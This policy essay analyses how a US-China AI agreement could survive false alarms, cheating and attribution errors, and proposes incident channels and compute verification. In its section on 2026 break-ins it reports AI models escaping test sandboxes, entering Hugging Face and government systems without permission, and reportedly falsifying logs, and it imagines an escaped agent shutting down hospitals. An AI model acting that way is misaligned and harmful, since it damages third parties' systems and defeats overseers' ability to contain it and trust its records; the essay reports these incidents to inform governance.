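Waiting for a second alarm gives a cheat more time, but it also makes the agreement more valuable to an honest state, so it doesn't necessarily make cheating more attractive. Compared with racing, the deal is worth 2 a month to a state that complies and 4 a month to an undetected cheat. If false alarms come in 20 percent of months and one alarm ends the deal, a complying state gains 10 on average before a false alarm ends it, while a cheat gains 6.7 before being detected. Under the two-alarm rule, the totals are 60 and about 18. Ending the deal after one alarm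 can thus weaken the incentive to comply, since a state has little to lose by breaking a deal that will soon collapse. But these totals count a benefit ten years away as heavily as one today, and they assume that nobody can win the race in the 4.4 months a cheat has on average under the two-alarm rule.

People seem to learn some of this patience without a theory. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for small sums of money. In most sessions, a computer reversed one move in eight at random. When the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible, players still cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time right after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, they did so 13 to 42 percent of the time. Successful players tended to let a first offence pass, and one common strategy was the two-alarm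 rule, retaliating permanently after two bad rounds in a row.

Frequent errors still reduced cooperation. In the treatment most favourable to cooperation, players cooperated 78 percent of the time with no errors, 82 percent when one move in sixteen went wrong, and 59 percent when one in eight did. The volunteers also had an easier task than governments would. They knew the exact error rate and saw what their partner had done, though not whether the partner had meant it. A government investigating a hacked server may not know who hacked it.

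### Half the accusations

Suppose a country suffers 20 serious incidents in a year and its rival ordered two of them. The country's investigators blame the rival for 90 percent of the incidents it ordered and clear it of 90 percent of the rest. On average, they make 1.8 correct accusations. They also wrongly blame the rival for 10 percent of the other 18 incidents, which is another 1.8. Half of the accusations are therefore false, even though the investigators are right 90 percent of the time.

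If the rival ordered none of the 20 incidents, the investigators would still accuse it twice a year on average. More crime would also make false accusations more common. If AI tools let criminals and amateurs raise the total to 40 incidents while the rival still ordered two, about two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

The government would make fewer false accusations if it required two teams to agree before accusing anyone. If each team were right 90 percent of the time and they made their mistakes independently, only one accusation in ten would be false in the original example. But the government would miss 19 percent of the attacks that the rival did order, compared with 10 percent if it relied on one team. A skilled forger could also fool both teams with the same planted evidence, and then their agreement would be little evidence that the rival was responsible.

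Even when a state correctly traces a cyber operation to a rival's territory or armed forces, it may not know whether the rival's government broke the deal. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists four kinds of uncertainty that can defeat attempts to slow an arms race: states mislead each other on purpose, their intelligence is imperfect, they misread what they see, and they do not fully control their own organisations. The Chinese break-ins that CrowdStrike reported within weeks of the 2015 agreement could have been an example of the last kind.

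The defender's suspicions also affect how other states behave. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky model a defender facing several possible attackers. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for more of the unexplained attacks and the others for fewer, so the others can attack more safely. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend partly on how Russia, North Korea and Iran behaved, even if none of them had signed it.

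Some improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always helps, but detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify can backfire, and so can insisting on too much certainty. Attackers know that a government that will act only on near-proof lets many real attacks go unpunished.

Public anger pushes governments the other way. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, work out when an uncertain victim should blame a suspect publicly. It should do so if the chance that blame will actually hurt the suspect is greater than

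(C − n)/(g + C)

where g is the victim's gain from blame that hurts, C is its cost from blame that fails, and n is its cost from saying nothing. Suppose g is 2 and C is 4. If silence costs 1, the victim needs to be 50 percent confident. If newspapers and opposition politicians raise the cost of silence to 3, about 17 percent is enough. The evidence is the same, but the government now accuses on a much weaker case.

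### Punishment that ends

If punishment is permanent, one mistake ends the agreement. The best-known alternative is tit for tat, in which each side does whatever the other did the month before. It became famous in the 1980s by winning computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But it works badly when there are false alarms. If Washington wrongly punishes Beijing in March, Beijing retaliates in April, Washington retaliates in May, and they keep taking turns. While the feud lasts, each averages 2.5 a month instead of 3. A second false alarm during the feud would set both racing at once, and under strict tit for tat neither would ever stop.

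A state can break the cycle by forgiving some offences at random. With these payoffs and reliable detection, it can forgive up to a third of them. A state that cheats gains 2 that month and loses 3 in the month its rival punishes it, so a two-thirds chance of punishment is enough to deter cheating.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that this generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors. When the others have adapted, contrition restores cooperation even faster. A contrite player who has wrongly defected accepts the punishment without hitting back, but to do this it has to know it was in the wrong. After a false alarm, the player in the wrong is the accuser, who may take months to learn that the accusation was mistaken.

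The two sides could also agree in advance that every alarm sends both back to racing for a fixed number of months, as the cartel does with its price wars. A month of cheating gains a state 2 but raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 60 percent. In a two-month punishment, the state loses about 3.6 compared with what it would otherwise average, so the added 55-percentage-point chance of punishment cancels the gain from cheating. Under this rule, the agreement never ends. Two honest states would hold back for 20 months on average, race for two, and start again, averaging 2.8 a month. If false alarms came in 20 percent of months, the punishment would have to last five months to deter cheating, because an alarm would be weaker evidence of it. The states would then spend half their time racing.

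Two months of racing would be an awkward punishment for breaking a limit on AI, though. Each side would keep any models it trained in that time, so the parties could not return to where they had been. A temporary penalty works better if it is reversible, like suspending a trade licence.

A fixed-length punishment also needs both sides to agree on when it starts. Cartel members all see the same price. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains that a signal everyone can see lets the players switch between punishment and cooperation together. But evidence of hacking is mostly private and often secret. Beijing might not know that Washington suspected a hack until the punishment arrived, and would then count it as a new attack.

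Punishment can be limited in strength as well as in time. In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) advises that a government trying to end an exchange of cyberattacks should make each reply slightly weaker than the attack it answers. If each reply were 80 percent as strong as the attack before it, the fifth reply would be about a third as strong as the original attack.

Answering each attack with a weaker one should make a conflict die down, but only if both sides measure force in the same way. If each side thought every attack it received was 25 percent stronger than its rival intended, replying with 80 percent of the perceived force would keep the conflict at the same level indefinitely. Axelrod gives good reasons to expect such errors. Cyber weapons can do much more or much less damage than their makers plan, and rivals may disagree about what counts as serious. Washington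 might see online support for a separatist movement as free speech, while the targeted government sees it as a threat to its survival.

### False flags, careful cheats and short races

Someone who wanted the agreement to fail could cause false alarms on purpose, but all these remedies assume that they happen by chance. One way to cause them is a false flag, an attack disguised as someone else's work. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers tend to imitate states that are already known for aggression and whose attacks are easy to recognise. China would be an obvious state to imitate for anyone trying to provoke Washington. A saboteur who could stage a convincing incident every month would need only two months to end the deal, compared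 with 35 years if false alarms happened by chance.

Baliga and colleagues recommend that a defender commit in advance to a retaliation policy that varies with the evidence. The defender may need to retaliate harder when the culprit is clear, but should sometimes hold back more than it otherwise would when the attribution is ambiguous. Their 2019 policy article, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, urges the United States to adopt this approach. It would make a false flag less useful to a saboteur, but it would also reward real attackers for obscuring the evidence, and a president might find it hard to hold back after promising strong retaliation.

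Patient rules are also weak because a careful cheat can learn them. Suppose a state cheats until an alarm sounds, behaves for one month, and then starts again. Under the two-alarm rule, the deal ends only if a false alarm falls in the month of good behaviour. Each month of cheating therefore carries only a 3 percent risk, and the state can expect to cheat in about 33 months over four and a half years. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, some players reported a similar trick, cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partners would blame the computer.

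Over ten years, this strategy would still bring the cheat less than honesty would (about 276 compared with 329), because the deal would usually have collapsed. Over two years, it would bring the cheat more (about 88 compared with 71). The other side could catch the cheat by also counting alarms over a longer period. The cheat would set off nearly five alarms a year, while an honest state would set off four or more in a year only about once in 450 years. But the cheat might have what it wanted before a year's alarms had been counted.

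If one side can win the race, the threat of retaliation loses its force because later punishment no longer matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work as soon as the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, or 5.7 months after two years. The time available to respond shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. With the example's invented payoffs and monitoring costs, the pause stops being worth policing after about 19 months.

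Gan assumes that every report of cheating is true, so the model has no false alarms. If the two-alarm rule is added to the model, a cheat that needs 12 months has about a 3 percent chance of finishing before two alarms come in a row. A cheat that needs five months has a 26 percent chance, compared with 1 percent if a single alarm were enough. The governments would have to become less patient as the pause went on, which would make an accidental collapse more likely.

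Gan finds that no amount of monitoring would deter two countries at the same level from cheating if any lead were decisive. An agreement could hold if a country needed a lead of about a year to gain a lasting advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that good verification could stop a defector from building a large lead, so it would have less to gain from cheating.

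Governments could also try to make losing less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and tries to convince its rival that it will not use that advantage to dominate. If the rival is not convinced, it may attack first, so a false alarm could start a war as well as end an agreement.

### Do cyber incidents usually escalate?

So far, governments have mostly responded to cyberattacks with restraint. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that victims who retaliate usually launch cyberattacks of their own, sometimes impose sanctions or make arrests, and rarely use military force. In the early 2000s, intruders in American military networks stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software in a campaign called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, largely because it could not be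 sure who was responsible, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*.

Governments hold back from retaliating even when they have a good idea who attacked them. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States did not publicly retaliate for the theft of 21.5 million people's data from federal personnel files. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States publicly blamed the country and imposed mostly symbolic sanctions. It had few targets for a response in kind, since North Korea has no comparable film studio.

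The few exceptions show how an escalation could begin. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators suspected Iraq. The attacks seemed to come through Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in California and Israel. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed hackers working for Hamas. Baliga and colleagues say this was apparently the first direct military response to a cyber threat. The two sides were already exchanging fire in Gaza, so the hacking did not start the violence.

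Both cases happened during fighting or when it looked likely, which is when officials are most inclined to misread evidence. Axelrod recalls the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, where North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer. Two days later, ambiguous signals suggested a second attack, which probably never happened, but President Johnson used it to justify a wider war.

The record of restraint may not last as AI makes attacks more numerous. Suppose that one incident in 1,000 is serious enough to bring a military response. The chance of at least one such response is about 10 percent over 100 incidents and 63 percent over 1,000. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that governments might let AI agents decide whether to retaliate because they are faster, even if their judgement is worse. More optimistically, it argues that if AI makes cyberattacks easier, victims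 could also retaliate with them more easily and would have less reason to use missiles.

A hack can end an agreement without starting a war, because a government that doesn't respond with force can still leave the talks. Past restraint may also be a poor guide to how governments would react under an agreement, because earlier intrusions usually broke no specific promise. The United States could treat the theft of its personnel files as ordinary spying and move on. If an agreement protected AI laboratories, a similar theft from one of them might violate it, and a president who ignored the theft would have to explain to Congress why the agreement was still worth keeping.

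## What should governments do in the first days after a serious incident?

Governments have the best chance of keeping a false alarm from ending an agreement if they act in the first few days, before either has publicly accused the other. They need an incident channel to do this, and setting one up involves much more than a telephone line. The United States and China agreed in September to create one, but by mid-November 2026 they had published no threshold for using it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so either could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

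### From a company's alarm to a president's desk

In most cases a company would have to act first. An engineer or a monitoring tool detects that a model has entered a system without permission, and the company tells its government. If officials judge that the incident meets a threshold both countries have agreed on, a duty officer sends the other government a short standard notice giving the time, the systems affected and the technical traces. Specialists from both countries then compare evidence, and in the most serious cases they brief their leaders, who speak directly to each other. Meanwhile both governments keep an earlier promise not to retaliate during a set inquiry period, perhaps 72 hours.

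If the victim detects the incident first, its government sends the notice, and the other government asks its companies whether they recognise the traces. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that notices could also cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world.

The inquiry period matters because the victim sees the damage before it knows the cause. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis might begin with a software fault, an unauthorised act or a government's order, and waiting to respond gives the victim time to find out which.

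Many proposals are modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987 and which exchange standard messages about arms control around the clock. But each government reported on its own weapons, so it already had the facts. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that private companies hold the facts about AI, and that some recent break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them.

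### What would the 2026 break-ins have triggered?

In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking ability, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models compromised parts of the company's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. It can take time to establish the facts of an incident like this.

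On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July but did not know which model was responsible or who was running it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI's technical report says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, and that the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

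If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government could have asked the US government about the intrusion on 16 July. American officials could have replied in good faith that they knew of no American involvement, but four days later that answer would have looked like a lie.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

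An incident in Australia is the closest example of what a channel between governments is meant to handle. In June 2026, during training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Because Australia is an American ally, the two governments had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had much more reason to suspect one if the model had entered a Chinese system.

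Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government tells the other. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave their views to VOA. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports the American government's proposal, and Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* offers a definition from the research institute IAPS. The table applies each test to the 2026 break-ins as if the victims had been in the other country.

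| Who proposed it | What would trigger a notice | Would the 2026 break-ins qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | An AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources | Yes |
| US government | An AI incident could threaten national security | Perhaps, if the model entered a government system |
| Chan | An incident causes serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |
| Elmgren and Koh | A danger to life or property requires an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |

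Triolo's threshold would produce many notices about incidents that harmed nobody. Stricter thresholds might produce none for years, and the two offices would then first use the channel during a disaster. Elmgren and Koh's proposal avoids this with three tiers of use and regular exchanges outside emergencies. The offices could include an intrusion like the Australian one in a routine report, but would call immediately about a hospital shutdown.

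Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a threshold also has to cover patterns of incidents. They add that officials need to know who has which data at each stage, or nobody can tell when an incident has crossed the threshold. In July, OpenAI had the warning signs and Hugging Face had the breach, but for several days neither company connected the two.

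### Getting companies to report

A duty to report incidents would help only if companies recognised them. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June and judged that it did not justify stopping the test, so they might not have reported it either. Governments would therefore also need to require companies to search their records when their government passed on a question from abroad. Anthropic's review shows that a search can turn up incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

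The American proposal before the September summit included neither duty. Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026) reports that it asked laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop AI-linked attacks from spreading. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) found that 60 percent of the American AI companies it reviewed published detailed information about new risks, while none of the Chinese companies did. Chinese companies may still tell their government things they do not tell the public. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

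The two governments would also need suitable people at each end of the channel. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the American team at the 2024 Geneva talks consisted of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign policy officials. They blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into trade disputes. Elmgren and Koh would pair a diplomatic office with a technical one in each country. In the United States these could be the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models before release. In China they could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator.

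Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to set thresholds and follow through, leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". Elmgren and Koh would still start before domestic reporting is fully developed, because the channel will take time to build and the risks are growing. That seems sensible, but until companies have to answer questions, each government can pass on only what companies choose to tell it.

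### A hospital network goes down

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a network of hospitals in Ohio. Neither the US nor the Chinese government knows that the agent escaped from a test at a small company in Hangzhou. It is running on rented servers in a third country and uses a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Without a channel, the first days might go as follows.

- **Hour 0:** Computers fail and ambulances start taking patients elsewhere.
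- **Hour 6:** Investigators identify the model as Chinese. This says little about who is using it, but a newspaper reports a Chinese AI attack.
- **Hour 10:** American diplomats ask the Chinese embassy, which knows nothing and refers the question to Beijing.
- **Hour 14:** The Pentagon requests a call on the military line between the two countries. That line needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, so the call cannot take place before hour 62.
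- **Hour 20:** Beijing denies any involvement, truthfully as far as its officials know. The company in Hangzhou has noticed that its agent is missing but is afraid to report it.
- **Hour 30:** A patient dies. Senators demand action, and the president orders a cyberattack on a Chinese network that investigators have linked to the agent.
- **Hour 40:** Chinese defenders discover the American attack, which looks unprovoked to them.
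- **Hour 62:** The call finally takes place, and the two governments now have two attacks to discuss.

With a working channel, the same accident could end differently.

- **Hour 4:** The American duty officer sends a notice with the time of the failure and the traces the agent left. It accuses nobody.
- **Hour 5:** The Chinese duty officer sends a standard reply saying that Beijing has received the notice and is investigating.
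- **Hour 8:** The Chinese regulator orders AI companies to check the traces against their records within a day.
- **Hour 20:** The company in Hangzhou recognises its agent. Chinese specialists send the Americans a way to shut it down.
- **Hour 22:** The agent stops, and the hospitals begin to restore their systems.
- **Hour 24:** The two presidents speak. The American president can tell the public what happened and who is helping to repair it.

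The second timeline is optimistic. OpenAI took four days to connect its own test with a breach that Hugging Face had announced. At that pace, the company in Hangzhou would recognise its agent around hour 100, after a 72-hour inquiry period had ended. If the agent belonged to a criminal in another country, Beijing could say only that no Chinese company had recognised it, and Washington would find that less convincing than a working shutdown command. Either answer would still give the president more information than a newspaper headline and an embassy that knew nothing.

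### Why calls go unanswered

The United States and China already have emergency hotlines, and China has repeatedly failed to answer them. They set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a military one in 2008, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). Elmgren and Koh report that China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the collision near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts.

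Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the chain of command for China's reluctance to talk after an incident. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes her as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A junior officer who picks up the phone might say something the leaders later regret. Guilt cannot explain all of this reluctance, since China was plainly the injured party in 1999.

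China also uses silence to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues. Elmgren and Koh say this left the military line effectively unusable, although China never formally suspended it. A government that treats answering the phone as a favour will refuse calls in a crisis, when the other side most needs to get through.

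The military line has worked at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the line to promise to call before any attack, according to Ruhl. China had good reason to take that call because it offered reassurance and required no decision from Beijing.

Governments could give duty officers a few messages to send without asking permission, such as "received" and "under investigation". Leaders would approve the wording in advance, so a junior officer could reply at night without making policy. Regular exchanges would also help, because officers used to sending routine messages would have less reason to fear sending another. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain such contacts if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow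 and both sides see some value in them. They also propose that both sides review each incident afterwards.

Experts disagree about whether the military should run the channel. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military line, because one country's automated defences could respond to suspicious activity in a way the other mistakes for an attack. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. The two governments could use both, with a civilian office handling the incident at the Ohio hospitals. A report of an AI agent inside a missile-warning network would have to go to the generals and then quickly to the presidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that any incident affecting nuclear command should reach the leaders of both countries fast.

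### Lies, delays and leaks

A hostile government might lie over the channel, just as the Soviet Union lied when it blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The receiving government should therefore rely on what it can test for itself. In the Ohio example, American specialists could see that the Chinese shutdown command worked. That would prove that someone in China controlled the agent, but not that its release was an accident. The company's records would be weaker evidence, because even an honest company's records can be false. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified logs to hide their activity.

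Outsiders could also fake a message from one government to the other. In a reply to Sisson's article, former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl suggests that the two countries agree on ways to verify voices and texts, and promise never to use AI to imitate or manipulate each other's official communications.

A government could use an inquiry to stall while its hackers finished their work. The victim should therefore stay free to block traffic, disconnect systems and prepare its forces, and its promise to wait should lapse if new attacks follow. The inquiry should also have a deadline. Suppose that retaliating against the wrong party would do 100 units of harm, and that each day of waiting does 5. If a government that retaliates at once has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, the expected harm is 50. If three days of inquiry would cut that chance to 10 percent, the expected harm falls to 25,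 with 10 from the risk of error and 15 from the delay. If another week would cut the chance only to 5 percent, it would prevent 5 units of harm and add 35. With these invented numbers, a short inquiry is better than retaliating at once or investigating for longer.

The most serious objection is that a notice reveals to an intruder what the victim has detected. If American defenders found a Chinese foothold in a power company's network and asked Beijing about it, Chinese intelligence would learn that the foothold had been discovered and might work out how. Elmgren and Koh would therefore keep attribution and intelligence out of the channel and handle states' clearly hostile acts elsewhere. But a government whose hospital systems have just failed often won't know whether the incident was a hostile act.

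A better test might be whether the incident is already visible. An intruder who has shut down a hospital knows what it did and which servers it used, so the victim reveals little by listing these details, and can leave out how it traced them. If an intrusion is not visible to the public, the victim would usually do better to keep watching it than to report it. The channel would then be of little use against espionage, but a hidden intrusion is less likely than a hospital shutdown to force a president to act within two days.

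A notice should describe what an agent did on the victim's machines and reveal as little as possible about how its developer built it, because companies have secrets to protect too. On 8 September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, and China called the charge groundless. American companies are unlikely to want to send details of their models to a Chinese regulator. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats incident reporting as safer than technical cooperation, because making Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable.

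### Putting some targets off limits

The two governments would have fewer emergencies to handle through the channel if both promised to leave certain systems alone. Experts from both countries have suggested such promises, but their proposals would forbid different things. The table compares three of these proposals with the infrastructure norm that UN experts recommended in 2015.

| Proposal | Protected systems | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
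|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson | Nuclear command and strategically important infrastructure | AI starting a cyberattack without human authority | Attacks that a human orders |
| Jiang | Nuclear command, with protections for energy, finance and healthcare | AI attacking nuclear command on its own | Attacks on nuclear command that a human orders |
| Kahl | Nuclear command | Any use of AI to interfere | Interference without AI |
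| UN norm | Critical infrastructure | Intentional damage or disruption | Espionage and planted access |

Under Sisson's rule, a government accused of an attack could clear itself of breaking the rule only by admitting that a human had ordered the attack. Both sides would also have to agree on how much a human must do to satisfy the rule. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Kahl's rule avoids that question but would require proof that the intruder had used AI.

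A ban on attacking nuclear command by any means would be clearer, and the danger justifies it. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy document leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. But both countries want to know what the other's nuclear forces are doing, and their commanders may want to be able to disable those forces in a war. The boundary is also hard to draw because, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University points out, some satellite links and missiles serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A government that listed the links it wanted to protect would also show its rival which ones mattered most.

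A ban on attacking hospitals would be easier to agree on, because shutting one down brings little military advantage, the damage is obvious, and neither government would want to defend doing it. The ban would not stop criminals from attacking hospitals, but it would make the channel easier to use. Any AI attack that disrupted a hospital could require an immediate notice, without officials having to estimate the harm first. The accused government would also find it easier to help with the investigation if it had already promised not to attack hospitals.

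MacCarthy and Schonander think that governments should wait to set red lines until regular technical exchanges have built some trust. That is probably right for nuclear command, where each government would have to give up an option its military values. Governments would give up much less with a promise about hospitals, so it could come early. So could a promise not to hack the incident channel, since both governments would need the channel to work.

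## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

Unlike an attack on a hospital, a forbidden training run or an army's use of software to choose targets could go unnoticed unless other governments looked for evidence. A large training run leaves traces in the chips, electricity and cooling equipment it needs. Breaking most rules on how AI is used leaves no comparable traces, because it may take only a change in software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on AI, but they apply only to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They would not cover a program that approves a missile launch if it ran on one ordinary server, as it could.

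### What would show that a human was involved?

If the United States and China wrote down Bessent's rule that a human must take part in every major military decision, each would need a way to show the other that it was complying.

Manuals and duty rosters would be the easiest evidence to provide, but they could show only that an officer was supposed to approve each strike, not that anyone did. Digitally signed approvals would be better evidence. Each officer could hold a cryptographic key, and the weapon would fire only if the officer had signed the order with it, and would record the time. If the records showed one officer approving forty targets in two minutes, the approval was probably a formality. But software with a copy of the key could produce the same signatures, and no army would show a rival its targeting records while the two might still have to fight.

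Checking for a manual switch would give away less. If a weapon could fire only after someone closed a circuit by hand, inspectors could test a few of these weapons without reading any code. The tests would show that a human had to act before those weapons fired, but not whether that human had any real say in choosing the target. They also wouldn't cover weapons the army had hidden.

Officers are probably the best witnesses, because they know whether they make decisions or just press a button when prompted. An army that removed humans from its decisions would have to retrain or dismiss many officers, and some might talk, although they would risk prison or worse by telling a foreign government.

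All this evidence could show that humans took part in some decisions, but it could not rule out a machine acting alone somewhere else, which the rule forbids. Governments could still agree to the rule, but they would have to rely mainly on each other's wish to keep control of their own weapons.

### Finding and counting the chips

A limit on training also requires proof that no forbidden training is happening, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm four things: that a data centre's owner has described its computing work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that the data centre is doing no other computing, and that no large data centre is hidden. A sensible cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but find only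 20 percent of hidden sites, the cheat would use a hidden site and have about a 20 percent chance of being caught.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip's serial number and follow it to a registered data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

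Owners would have to declare the chips they already have. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in, and argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could use a different machine to answer in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026)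 suggests using such checks to enforce American export controls, which would also test them for later international agreements. The test would be realistic because smugglers would try to defeat the checks, but Chinese officials might associate the technology with restrictions they resent.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these figures, expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after further work.

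The size of a site can be measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing power. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. If a government was hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

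### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for how the chips' time is used. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the owner can prove that permitted work used nearly all of them, too few remain for a forbidden training run. Power meters would help, because chips that use more electricity than the declared work requires are probably doing something else. Cloud companies already know which customers rent their chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses treating these companies like banks, which have to watch for suspicious transactions. But many organisations own their chips and have no cloud provider to monitor their use.

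The owner proves what its chips did by keeping records and letting someone repeat a sample of the work. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. An inspector picks one interval at random. A separate set of computers repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result is close to the later one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were. But an owner may be able to fake records of training that never took place, and researchers are still looking for reliable tests to detect this.

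Repeating the work requires a copy of the model, which its owner wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose that the two governments jointly guard a small computing centre. The inspecting government supplies and looks after the computers, so it can trust the results. The other government controls the surrounding building, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves, so that only a short verdict such as "pass" or "fail" gets out. If the tests required judgement, an AI auditor might eventually run them, and the governments could wipe its memory afterwards, which they can't do with a human inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists such centres among the things governments would have to start developing early.

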